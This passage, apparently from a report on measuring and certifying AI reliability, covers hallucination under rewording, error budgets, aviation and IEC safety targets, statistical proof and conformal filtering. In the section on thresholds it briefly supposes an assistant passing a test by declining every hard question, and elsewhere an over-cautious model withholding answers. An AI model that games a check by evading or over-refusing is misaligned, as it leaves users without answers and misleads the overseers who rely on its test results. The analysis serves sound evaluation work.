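perplexity = exp(−(1/N) Σ ln pᵢ).

Two tokens with probabilities of 0.5 and 0.125 have a perplexity of 4. If a typing error lowers the first probability to 0.005, the perplexity rises to 40. Haller and colleagues could check perplexity against the training text of one model family, OLMo, because its developers have published that text. Statements with high perplexity contained word sequences that were rarer in the text.

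The probes for Llama 3.1 8B scored at least 0.96 on simple, unaltered statements. Their scores fell as perplexity rose, as did those of a third method, which asks the model directly whether a statement is true. The researchers trained a new probe for each kind of alteration, so the decline is not simply a result of testing probes trained on clean text on altered text.

The decline was about as steep for questions that the model had answered correctly in an ordinary benchmark, so a right answer to one wording is weak evidence that the model will recognise the same fact in another. Larger models were not reliably more stable. The 70-billion-parameter Llama model declined fastest with one type of probe, although larger models gave slightly more stable results with the direct question.

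Familiarity only partly explains how stable a model's representations are. Translation did not raise perplexity, but it made true and false statements harder to separate. Representations of sociology and marketing were more stable than those of history, and topics that looked more familiar to the model were not consistently more stable. More training text on a subject might therefore do little to stabilise a model's answers about it.

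Haller and colleagues conclude that fragile knowledge probably plays a key part in unstable answers. This is plausible, but their experiment shows only that the two occur under similar conditions. They did not repair a representation and then check whether the answer improved. A probe that reads only the last token may miss information that is stored elsewhere or that the model would recover by writing out its reasoning. Some of the alterations, such as random punctuation, are rare in real questions.

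The result also matters for hallucination detectors that read activations, because they might fail on the same inputs as the model. The risk is smaller if the detector reads the model's own answer, which is normally spelt correctly even when the question is misspelt.

### The same question on different days

An answer can change even when the prompt stays the same. *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, a 2026 report by the British fact-checking charity Full Fact, describes a test in which its staff asked leading chatbots the same 22 questions every day for ten weeks. They scored the answers for factuality, transparency, timeliness, consistency and civic responsibility. *Beş yapay zeka sohbet botu doğruluk testine tabi tutuldu*, a Turkish news report on the results by TRT Haber, lists the five chatbots as Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, DeepSeek and Grok. The full schedule would yield about 7,700 answers.

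Many of the answers were accurate, and no model repeated the central misinformation on the sensitive civic topics. The errors that did occur had different causes:

- **Changes between runs.** Asked when England last won a major football trophy, several models gave the right answer, 2025, on some days and 2022 on others. The correct answer stayed the same throughout.
- **Outdated facts.** On 15 September, DeepSeek named Keir Starmer as prime minister, although Andy Burnham had taken over in July. Gemini and Claude sometimes gave a weekly asylum payment of £8.86, a rate that had changed to £9.95 in June 2025.
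- **Faulty calculation.** On 4 August, Gemini reported 12,210 small-boat arrivals for the first half of 2026. It had subtracted July's 2,316 arrivals from a total of 14,526 that also included 1 August.

Only the football example clearly shows instability, and it shows it over time, not under rewording. Full Fact's definition of consistency covers both, but asking an identical question every day tests only consistency over time. Daily testing also can't separate random variation from an update to the model or a change in the sources it finds. To do that, a tester would have to ask each question several times on the same day, and in several wordings.

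When a chatbot's answer changes over time, the change can be an improvement. In a separate test in August 2026, Full Fact asked chatbots about claims before and after publishing its fact checks. It found 39 major errors, some of which the chatbots later corrected. A system that searches the web should change its answer when better evidence appears, so a stability test has to hold the evidence fixed, for instance by using the same copy of a patient's record in every run.

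### Pauses that become sentences

In speech recognition, the perturbation can be a stretch without speech. *Careless Whisper* (Koenecke, Choi et al., 2024) studied OpenAI's transcription model Whisper using recordings of people with and without aphasia, a language disorder that often follows a stroke. About 1% of the transcripts contained whole phrases or sentences that nobody had spoken, and 38% of these hallucinations were potentially harmful, for example because they added violence to a harmless story. Hallucinations were more common in recordings with longer stretches without speech, which are typical of aphasia.

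The researchers looked for invented text by transcribing the same recordings twice and examining the passages that differed. This method could miss invented text that was identical both times, so the true rate may be higher than 1%. They also compared different recordings instead of adding pauses to the same one, so the pauses may not be the only cause. A hospital could test this directly by inserting five seconds of silence into a recording and checking whether new text appears.

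The tests used versions of Whisper from 2023. OpenAI has since added an optional setting that skips long silences when the software detects a possible hallucination. The danger still applies to AI scribes, because gaps in the audio can also mislead the model that writes the note. In the consultation that Fox and colleagues describe, the model recorded an inaudible answer as an aspirin allergy.

### A joint measure

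A hallucination rate from one wording can be too low for real use. Suppose the hospital assistant hallucinates on 1% of correctly spelt questions and 8% of misspelt ones, and clinicians misspell something in one question out of ten. The rate in use is

0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 8% = 1.7%,

well above the 1% that a test with perfect spelling would report. Measuring stability alone would not fix this, because a stability test, like semantic entropy, misses a falsehood that the model repeats every time.

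A joint measure of both failures would be the share of all questions that produce no hallucination under any tested wording. In the table, the hospital asks each of five questions in three wordings. The third wording includes a mistaken belief, such as "I think it's 10 mg".

| Question | Correct spelling | Typing error | Mistaken belief | No hallucination in any wording? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current amlodipine dose | Right | False | Right | No |
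| Allergies | False | False | False | No |
| Date of the last blood test | Right | Right | Right | Yes |
| Reason for stopping an earlier drug | Right | Declined | False | No |
| Latest kidney result | Declined | Declined | Declined | Yes |

With correct spelling, the assistant hallucinates on one of the five questions (20%). Across all 15 answers, the rate is 33%. The joint score is 40%, because only two of the five questions have no hallucination in any wording. The assistant gives the same wrong answer to the allergy question in every wording, so a test of agreement would pass it. The kidney question passes the joint measure only because the assistant never answers it. The hospital should therefore also report the share of questions answered correctly in every wording, which is 20% here.

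Similar strict scores already exist for accuracy. Humanity's First Exam gives credit only when a model answers every question in a family correctly. *Frontier models still lag behind humans at robust belief* describes a test of reasoning about people's beliefs in which a model must get every variant of a question right. On that test, GPT-5.5 scored 67.4 and humans scored 87.5, while the best model in 2023 scored 12.3. Unlike these scores, the joint measure accepts abstentions, because it is meant to count false statements.

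The score depends on how many wordings the tester tries. If the assistant hallucinates on 2% of questions under each of ten wordings, the joint score could range from 80%, if a different 2% fail each time, to 98%, if the same 2% always fail. Two systems' scores are comparable only if both are tested with the same wordings and the same number of runs. The grader's mistakes also accumulate. A grader that wrongly flags 2% of sound answers at random would fail about 18% of questions that the assistant answered soundly under all ten wordings.

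Some of the failures will come from chance instead of wording. As in a stability test, the hospital can estimate how many by repeating the original prompts, in this case running each one as many times as it has wordings. The hospital would need to reduce these failures too, since they would occur even if every clinician typed perfectly.

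## Setting a threshold and showing that a system meets it

A system that gives a million answers a day with an error rate of 0.1% makes 1,000 errors a day. Suppose its users catch 90% of them, and one in a hundred of the rest causes serious harm. The system then seriously harms one person a day on average. To bring this down to one person a year with the same users, the developer would have to cut the error rate to about one error in 365,000 answers.

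### Error budgets

The same calculation run backwards gives an error budget, the highest error rate that keeps harm within a chosen limit. Let N be the number of answers in a period, c the share of errors that people catch, s the share of uncaught errors that cause harm, and H the number of harmful events the operator will tolerate in that period. Then

maximum error rate = H / (N × (1 − c) × s).

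Suppose clinicians ask the hospital assistant 500 dose questions a day and catch 90% of the wrong doses, and one uncaught wrong dose in a hundred injures a patient. The hospital tolerates one such injury in ten years, during which the assistant gives 1,825,000 answers. The maximum rate of wrong doses is then 1 / (1,825,000 × 0.1 × 0.01), or about 0.055% of answers. A limit of 1% would allow about 18 injuries over the same period.

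The result depends heavily on c, which hospitals rarely know. If clinicians catch only half of the wrong doses, the maximum rate falls to 0.011%. A hospital could estimate c by planting wrong doses in a training exercise and counting how many the clinicians catch. s also varies, because a wrong dose of a blood thinner is more dangerous than a wrong dose of a vitamin. Each kind of error therefore needs its own maximum rate.

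No formula gives the value of H. In its overview of the industrial safety standard IEC 61508, the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC, 2022) describes tolerable risk as the risk people accept in a given context, based on society's current values. Article 15 of the EU AI Act leaves the choice of H to the provider.

### Targets in aviation and industry

Aviation regulators require failures with worse consequences to be rarer. The table gives the limits for large aircraft from *System Design and Analysis* (2024), guidance from the US Federal Aviation Administration.

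| Failure | Typical effect | Highest average probability per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | Physical discomfort for passengers | About 1 in 1,000 |
| Major | Much smaller safety margins, possibly injuries | About 1 in 100,000 |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injury to a few people | About 1 in 10 million |
| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, normally with loss of the aircraft | About 1 in 1 billion |

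British regulators derived the last figure from their work on Concorde in the 1960s. They put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight hours and estimated that faults in aircraft systems caused a tenth of them. They therefore set a budget of one accident per 10 million hours for all such faults together. They then assumed that an aircraft had at most 100 possible catastrophic failures and divided the budget equally among them. A hospital could divide an error budget in the same way among wrong doses, invented allergies and omitted drugs.

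The one-in-a-billion figure therefore rests on rough assumptions, and the FAA does not treat it as sufficient. A manufacturer that meets it still does not comply if experience indicates that the catastrophic failure can occur. With narrow exceptions, the FAA also prohibits designs in which a single fault could cause a catastrophe, however improbable the fault is.

Under the industrial safety standard IEC 61508, engineers first estimate how often an accident would happen without a protective device, then work out how much the device must reduce that frequency. The standard has four safety integrity levels. A device at level 1 reduces the frequency by a factor of 10 to 100, and each further level multiplies that range by ten, reaching 10,000 to 100,000 at level 4. In an example from IEC (2022), a hazard would kill someone about once every ten years without the device. A device with a reduction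 factor of 80 makes that once every 800 years, so it may fail about once in every 80 times it has to act.

Engineers allow much higher failure rates for people. Guidance on control systems from HSE, Britain's workplace safety regulator, assumes that an operator in a well-designed plant fails to take the right action one time in ten. With exceptional care over alarms, instructions and training, designers may assume one in a hundred at best. These figures are design assumptions, not measurements, and the FAA does not think the probability of crew errors can feasibly be calculated at present. HSE's figures are also for an operator responding to an alarm. A clinician who reads a wrong dose in fluent text gets no alarm, so assuming that clinicians catch 90% of errors may be too optimistic.

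Measured human error rates vary with the task. In the triage study by Gourabathina and colleagues, individual physicians disagreed with the majority in 9.5% of cases, and human raters missed about 9% of the questions in Humanity's First Exam. Neither figure measures how often a doctor misreads a dose in a record.

### How many trials a proof takes

Suppose a tester asks n independent questions and finds no errors. If the true error rate is p, the chance of such a clean result is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%. Since the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, the bound is roughly

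3/n.

A single error raises it to about 4.75/n.

| Limit to prove | Trials needed with no errors | Trials needed with one error |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 300 | 475 |
| 0.1% | 3,000 | 4,750 |
| 0.01% | 30,000 | 47,500 |

Showing that a system meets the hospital's budget of 0.055% would take about 5,500 error-free trials, and the stricter budget of 0.011% would take about 27,000. Roy Choudhury and colleagues reported 140 correct answers out of 140, for which the rule gives an upper bound of 2.1% on the error rate. They reported a bound of 2.7% because they used a two-sided interval, which is wider.

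A system's error rate has to be well below the limit for it to pass reliably. An assistant with a true error rate of 0.5% would answer 300 questions without an error only 22% of the time, so a 300-question test that allows no errors would usually reject it, even if the limit is 1%. A test with 2,000 questions that allows up to 12 errors gives the same protection against systems that exceed the limit and passes this assistant about 79% of the time.

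Long tests also need very accurate grading. An automated grader that wrongly flags 2% of correct answers would produce about 60 false alarms in 3,000 trials, so a person would have to check every flagged answer.

Proving a rate of one failure per billion flight hours by flying would take 3 billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years. Engineers can instead combine evidence about separate parts. If two independent systems each fail once in 100,000 hours, both will fail in the same hour about once in 10 billion hours.

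The hospital could use the same reasoning. Suppose the assistant gives a wrong dose less than 1% of the time, and a database check misses less than 1% of wrong doses. If the two fail independently, fewer than 0.01% of answers contain a wrong dose that reaches a clinician. Testing them separately would take about 300 answers with no wrong dose and 300 wrong doses, all caught by the check, instead of 30,000 trials of the whole system. But an outdated medication list could cause both to fail at once. The FAA asks manufacturers to look for such common causes, including shared design and maintenance errors, before multiplying probabilities.

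### Related questions and rare cases

The n in the 3/n rule is the number of independent trials, and questions about the same patient are not independent. Suppose the hospital writes ten questions about each of 30 patients. One badly scanned record could make the assistant fail all ten questions about that patient. If errors on the same patient's questions have an average correlation of 0.5, the formula for effective votes shows that each set of ten counts as about 1.8 independent questions. All 300 then count as about 55, and a test with no errors shows only that the error rate is below about 5.5%. With a correlation of 1, they count as 30, and the bound is 10%.

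A test that finds no errors can't be used to estimate this correlation, so the cautious solution is to ask one question per patient, or to count patients instead of questions. Errors on rewordings of the same question are also correlated, as are errors on repeated runs. Repeating 30 questions ten times each shows how consistent the assistant is on those 30, but gives little information about other questions.

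Even a large, independent sample can put a bound only on the average error rate. Suppose 1% of dose questions concern patients on dialysis, and the assistant gets 5% of these wrong. These errors add 0.05 percentage points to the overall rate. A random test of 300 questions would include about three dialysis questions, and the assistant would probably answer all three correctly. Showing that the error rate for dialysis patients is below 1% takes 300 questions about them, all answered correctly, and doing the same for ten such groups takes 3,000.

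Random testing cannot rule out a particular wording that always fails, because the sample may never include it. Testers can search for such wordings, but finding none does not prove that none exist, as the attacks on image classifiers showed. Averages also hide how severe the failures are. For this reason, Rabanser and colleagues exclude safety violations from their overall reliability score and treat any deterioration in safety as a breach of a hard limit. If the score included them, an agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe in the remaining 1% could still score well.

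### Answering fewer questions

A system that misses its limit may still meet it on the questions it is most confident about. A risk-coverage curve shows what share of the questions it can answer within the limit. The tester ranks the answers by confidence, withholds progressively more of the least confident ones, and plots the error rate among the remaining answers against coverage, the share of questions answered. The table gives four points on such a curve for an imaginary test of 1,000 questions.

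| Coverage | Answers given | Wrong answers | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1,000 | 50 | 5% |
| 90% | 900 | 18 | 2% |
| 80% | 800 | 8 | 1% |
| 50% | 500 | 4 | 0.8% |

The first 100 withheld answers include 32 wrong ones, and the next 100 include 10. Lowering coverage from 80% to 50% withholds only four more wrong answers, along with 296 right ones. The four wrong answers still given at 50% coverage were given with high confidence, so this assistant could not reach a 0.1% error rate without withholding nearly everything.

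The 1% rate at 80% coverage is also only an estimate. With eight errors in 800 answers, the 95% upper bound is about 1.8%. The true rate could be higher still if the developer chose the cutoff using the same questions, since this would favour a cutoff that did well on them by chance. The developer has to fix the cutoff before testing it on new questions.

Asaria and colleagues summarise the whole curve by the area under it, and a smaller area is better. Across their six small models, withholding low-confidence answers reduced the area by 7% to 28% compared with no selection. The area helps in comparing confidence scores, but it does not show whether a system meets a particular limit at a useful level of coverage.

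### Removing doubtful claims

For long answers, a system can delete individual claims instead of withholding the whole text. Mohri and Hashimoto (2024), in *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*, showed how to choose the cutoff so that the remaining text is entirely correct with a chosen probability. They used conformal prediction, a statistical method that needs no assumptions about how the model works. It has five steps:

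1. People collect n questions similar to those the system will receive, split the model's answers into claims, and mark each claim as right or wrong.
2. Software gives each claim a confidence score. In the most successful version, the model writes five more answers to the same question, and the score is the number that contain the claim.
3. For each of the n answers, the software finds the lowest cutoff at which every remaining claim is right.
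4. It ranks these n cutoffs and picks the one in position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, where α is the tolerated share of answers with an error.
5. For every new answer, it deletes all claims that score below that cutoff.

Suppose one summary states the amlodipine dose, which appears in all five extra answers, and a wrong start date, which appears in two. That summary needs a cutoff of 3 to remove the wrong date. With 99 marked summaries and α = 10%, the software picks the 90th-lowest cutoff. The cutoff a new summary needs is equally likely to fall in any of the 100 places in the combined ranking, so the chance that it is no higher than the one the software picked is at least 90%.

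The method needs at least 1/α − 1 marked answers, so a guarantee of 99.9% takes at least 999. This is fewer than the 3,000 clean trials needed for a 0.1% limit, partly because the 3/n rule gives 95% confidence about the particular system tested, while the conformal guarantee is an average over all the sets of marked answers the developer might have collected. Any one set may give a worse result.

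Mohri and Hashimoto tested the method on GPT-4 with 50 questions from each of three datasets. Fewer than a third of the original biographies were free of errors. Filtering raised this share to about 80% while keeping around half of the claims. Removing a quarter of the claims raised the share of correct answers by about 15 percentage points on questions from Google searches, and removing a tenth raised it by about the same amount on mathematics problems. But across repeated random splits of the questions into calibration and test halves, the share of correct answers had a standard deviation of about nine percentage points. A hospital that calibrated once with so few examples could end up well below its target.

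The guarantee also holds only on average across subjects. Cherian, Gibbs and Candès (2024), in *Large language model validity via enhanced conformal prediction methods*, point out that the filter may be less trustworthy on some topics than on others, and develop a version that adapts to the topic. *Conformal Language Model Reasoning with Coherent Factuality* (2025) deals with chains of reasoning, where deleting one step can leave the next without support. Its method aims to keep a set of claims that are both factual and coherent.

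An empty answer contains no false claims, so a filter can meet any target by deleting everything. This is a risk when a model repeats its errors. If the assistant invents the same penicillin allergy in all five extra answers, only a cutoff above the maximum score removes it. If more than 10% of the marked summaries contain such an error, a 90% guarantee will force the software to delete every claim in every summary. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) found in *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?* that strict targets left many answers empty or uninformative. They recommend reporting the share of non-empty answers and whether the remaining text contains enough to answer the question.

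### When the questions or the model change

Both kinds of proof assume that future inputs resemble the test inputs. Conformal prediction requires the marked examples and future cases to be exchangeable, meaning that reordering them would not change their joint probability. A hospital breaks this assumption if it calibrates the assistant on questions from cardiologists and then offers it to paediatricians, or if it later changes the format of its records.

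Chen and colleagues calibrated the filter on claims written by GPT-4 and applied it to answers from a smaller model, Qwen3-4B. The share of fully correct answers could fall below the target, most clearly in mathematics. In another test, they replaced some correct claims with plausible false ones, and that share dropped sharply. Adding enough false claims to the calibration data brought it back to the target but left far more answers empty. *Two-Sided Conformal Evidence Sets for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) likewise concludes that a shift in the inputs requires recalibration, and that a higher threshold alone cannot make up for an unreliable score.

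A model update can invalidate earlier test results even if the questions stay the same. Princeton University's *Response to Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026) recommends retesting at regular intervals, because an update can change reliability in ways that accuracy does not reveal. Other industries have the same problem. According to IEC (2022), a British study of 34 incidents involving control systems traced 20% of them to changes made after commissioning. For any modification to a certified aircraft, the FAA expects at least an assessment of whether the existing safety case still applies.

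A hospital that rents a model can ask the supplier for a fixed version and repeat the full test before it accepts a new one. It can also check a sample of the model's answers in use, which limits the damage from a change but does not replace the test. Suppose an unnoticed change raises the error rate for dose questions to 2%, or ten wrong doses a day. A pharmacist who reviews 20 random dose answers a day will find the first error after two and a half days on average, by which time the model will have given about 25 wrong doses.

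### The dispute over thresholds

Rabanser and colleagues suggest that an organisation could require minimum scores for consistency and safety before it moves an agent from a pilot to production, much as aircraft systems need certification before they enter service. A fixed minimum forces the developer to produce evidence before anyone relies on the system, but developers can game it, as the researchers acknowledge. Suppose a test requires an assistant to answer 300 questions without an error. An assistant with a true error rate of 1% has about a 5% chance of passing. If the developer can repeat the test 20 times with new questions and report only the best result, that chance rises to about 63%. An outside tester who records every attempt would prevent this, and requiring the assistant to answer a minimum share of the questions would stop it from passing by declining every hard one.

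The harm done by keeping a useful system out of use is harder to deal with, because a limit derived only from tolerable harm doesn't account for the harm that already occurs without the system. Suppose doctors who look up doses themselves get 0.5% wrong and the assistant gets 0.1% wrong, which is above the hospital's limit of 0.055%. If the hospital waits six months for a better version, its doctors will make about 450 errors in 90,000 lookups, compared with 90 if they had used the assistant.

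The Princeton researchers would reduce that drawback by making requirements rise with autonomy. Moderate reliability could be enough if a person approves the system's output, but not if the system works on its own in a critical domain. In March 2026, they judged from models released up to late 2025 that no agent came close to the 99.9% minimum for such work. The weakness of this approach is that a developer can call a system an assistant even if its users approve everything it writes, and then the lower requirement protects nobody. A system that abstains too often can make this worse, because every question it passes to a person leaves less time for checking. The lower requirement is justified only if somebody has measured how many errors the users catch. Similarly, the FAA expects aircraft manufacturers to verify that a crew will recognise a warning and has a reasonable chance of responding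 in time.

Another approach is to detect and contain errors instead of setting a maximum error rate. Its main advantage is that a developer can often limit the damage from a single error, whereas very low error rates are nearly impossible to prove. An agent that books appointments can keep a log and reverse a mistaken booking, and Princeton University considers such rollback especially important where no person checks the output. This allows earlier deployment of systems whose mistakes are reversible. It works less well for errors such as a wrong drug dose, which nobody can undo once a nurse has given it. An operator can also make its record look good by detecting few errors, since undetected errors do not appear in it. A detector that blocks too many answers reduces coverage, just as an over-cautious model does. Containment therefore still needs thresholds for the share of errors the detector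 catches and the share of correct answers it blocks.

A fourth option is to compare the system with the people or tools it would replace. This accounts for what is lost by withholding the system, and it penalises abstaining too often if unanswered questions count as work left for staff. But a developer can choose a weak comparison, such as exhausted staff or outdated software, and few hospitals have measured their own error rates. A system and a person with the same average accuracy can also pose different risks. In Gourabathina and colleagues' study, GPT-4o was about as accurate as individual physicians but seemed less stable. A model can also repeat the same error throughout a hospital, whereas a doctor's misconception affects that doctor's patients.

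The comparison is most convincing when the doctors and the assistant answer the same questions. For a month, the hospital could have its doctors look up doses as usual while the assistant answers the same questions, misspellings included, without the doctors seeing its answers. Pharmacists could then grade both sets of answers without knowing which came from the assistant. At 500 questions a day, this would yield about 15,000 pairs of answers, which is enough to detect the difference between 0.5% and 0.1% in the example above but too few to show a rate as low as 0.01%.
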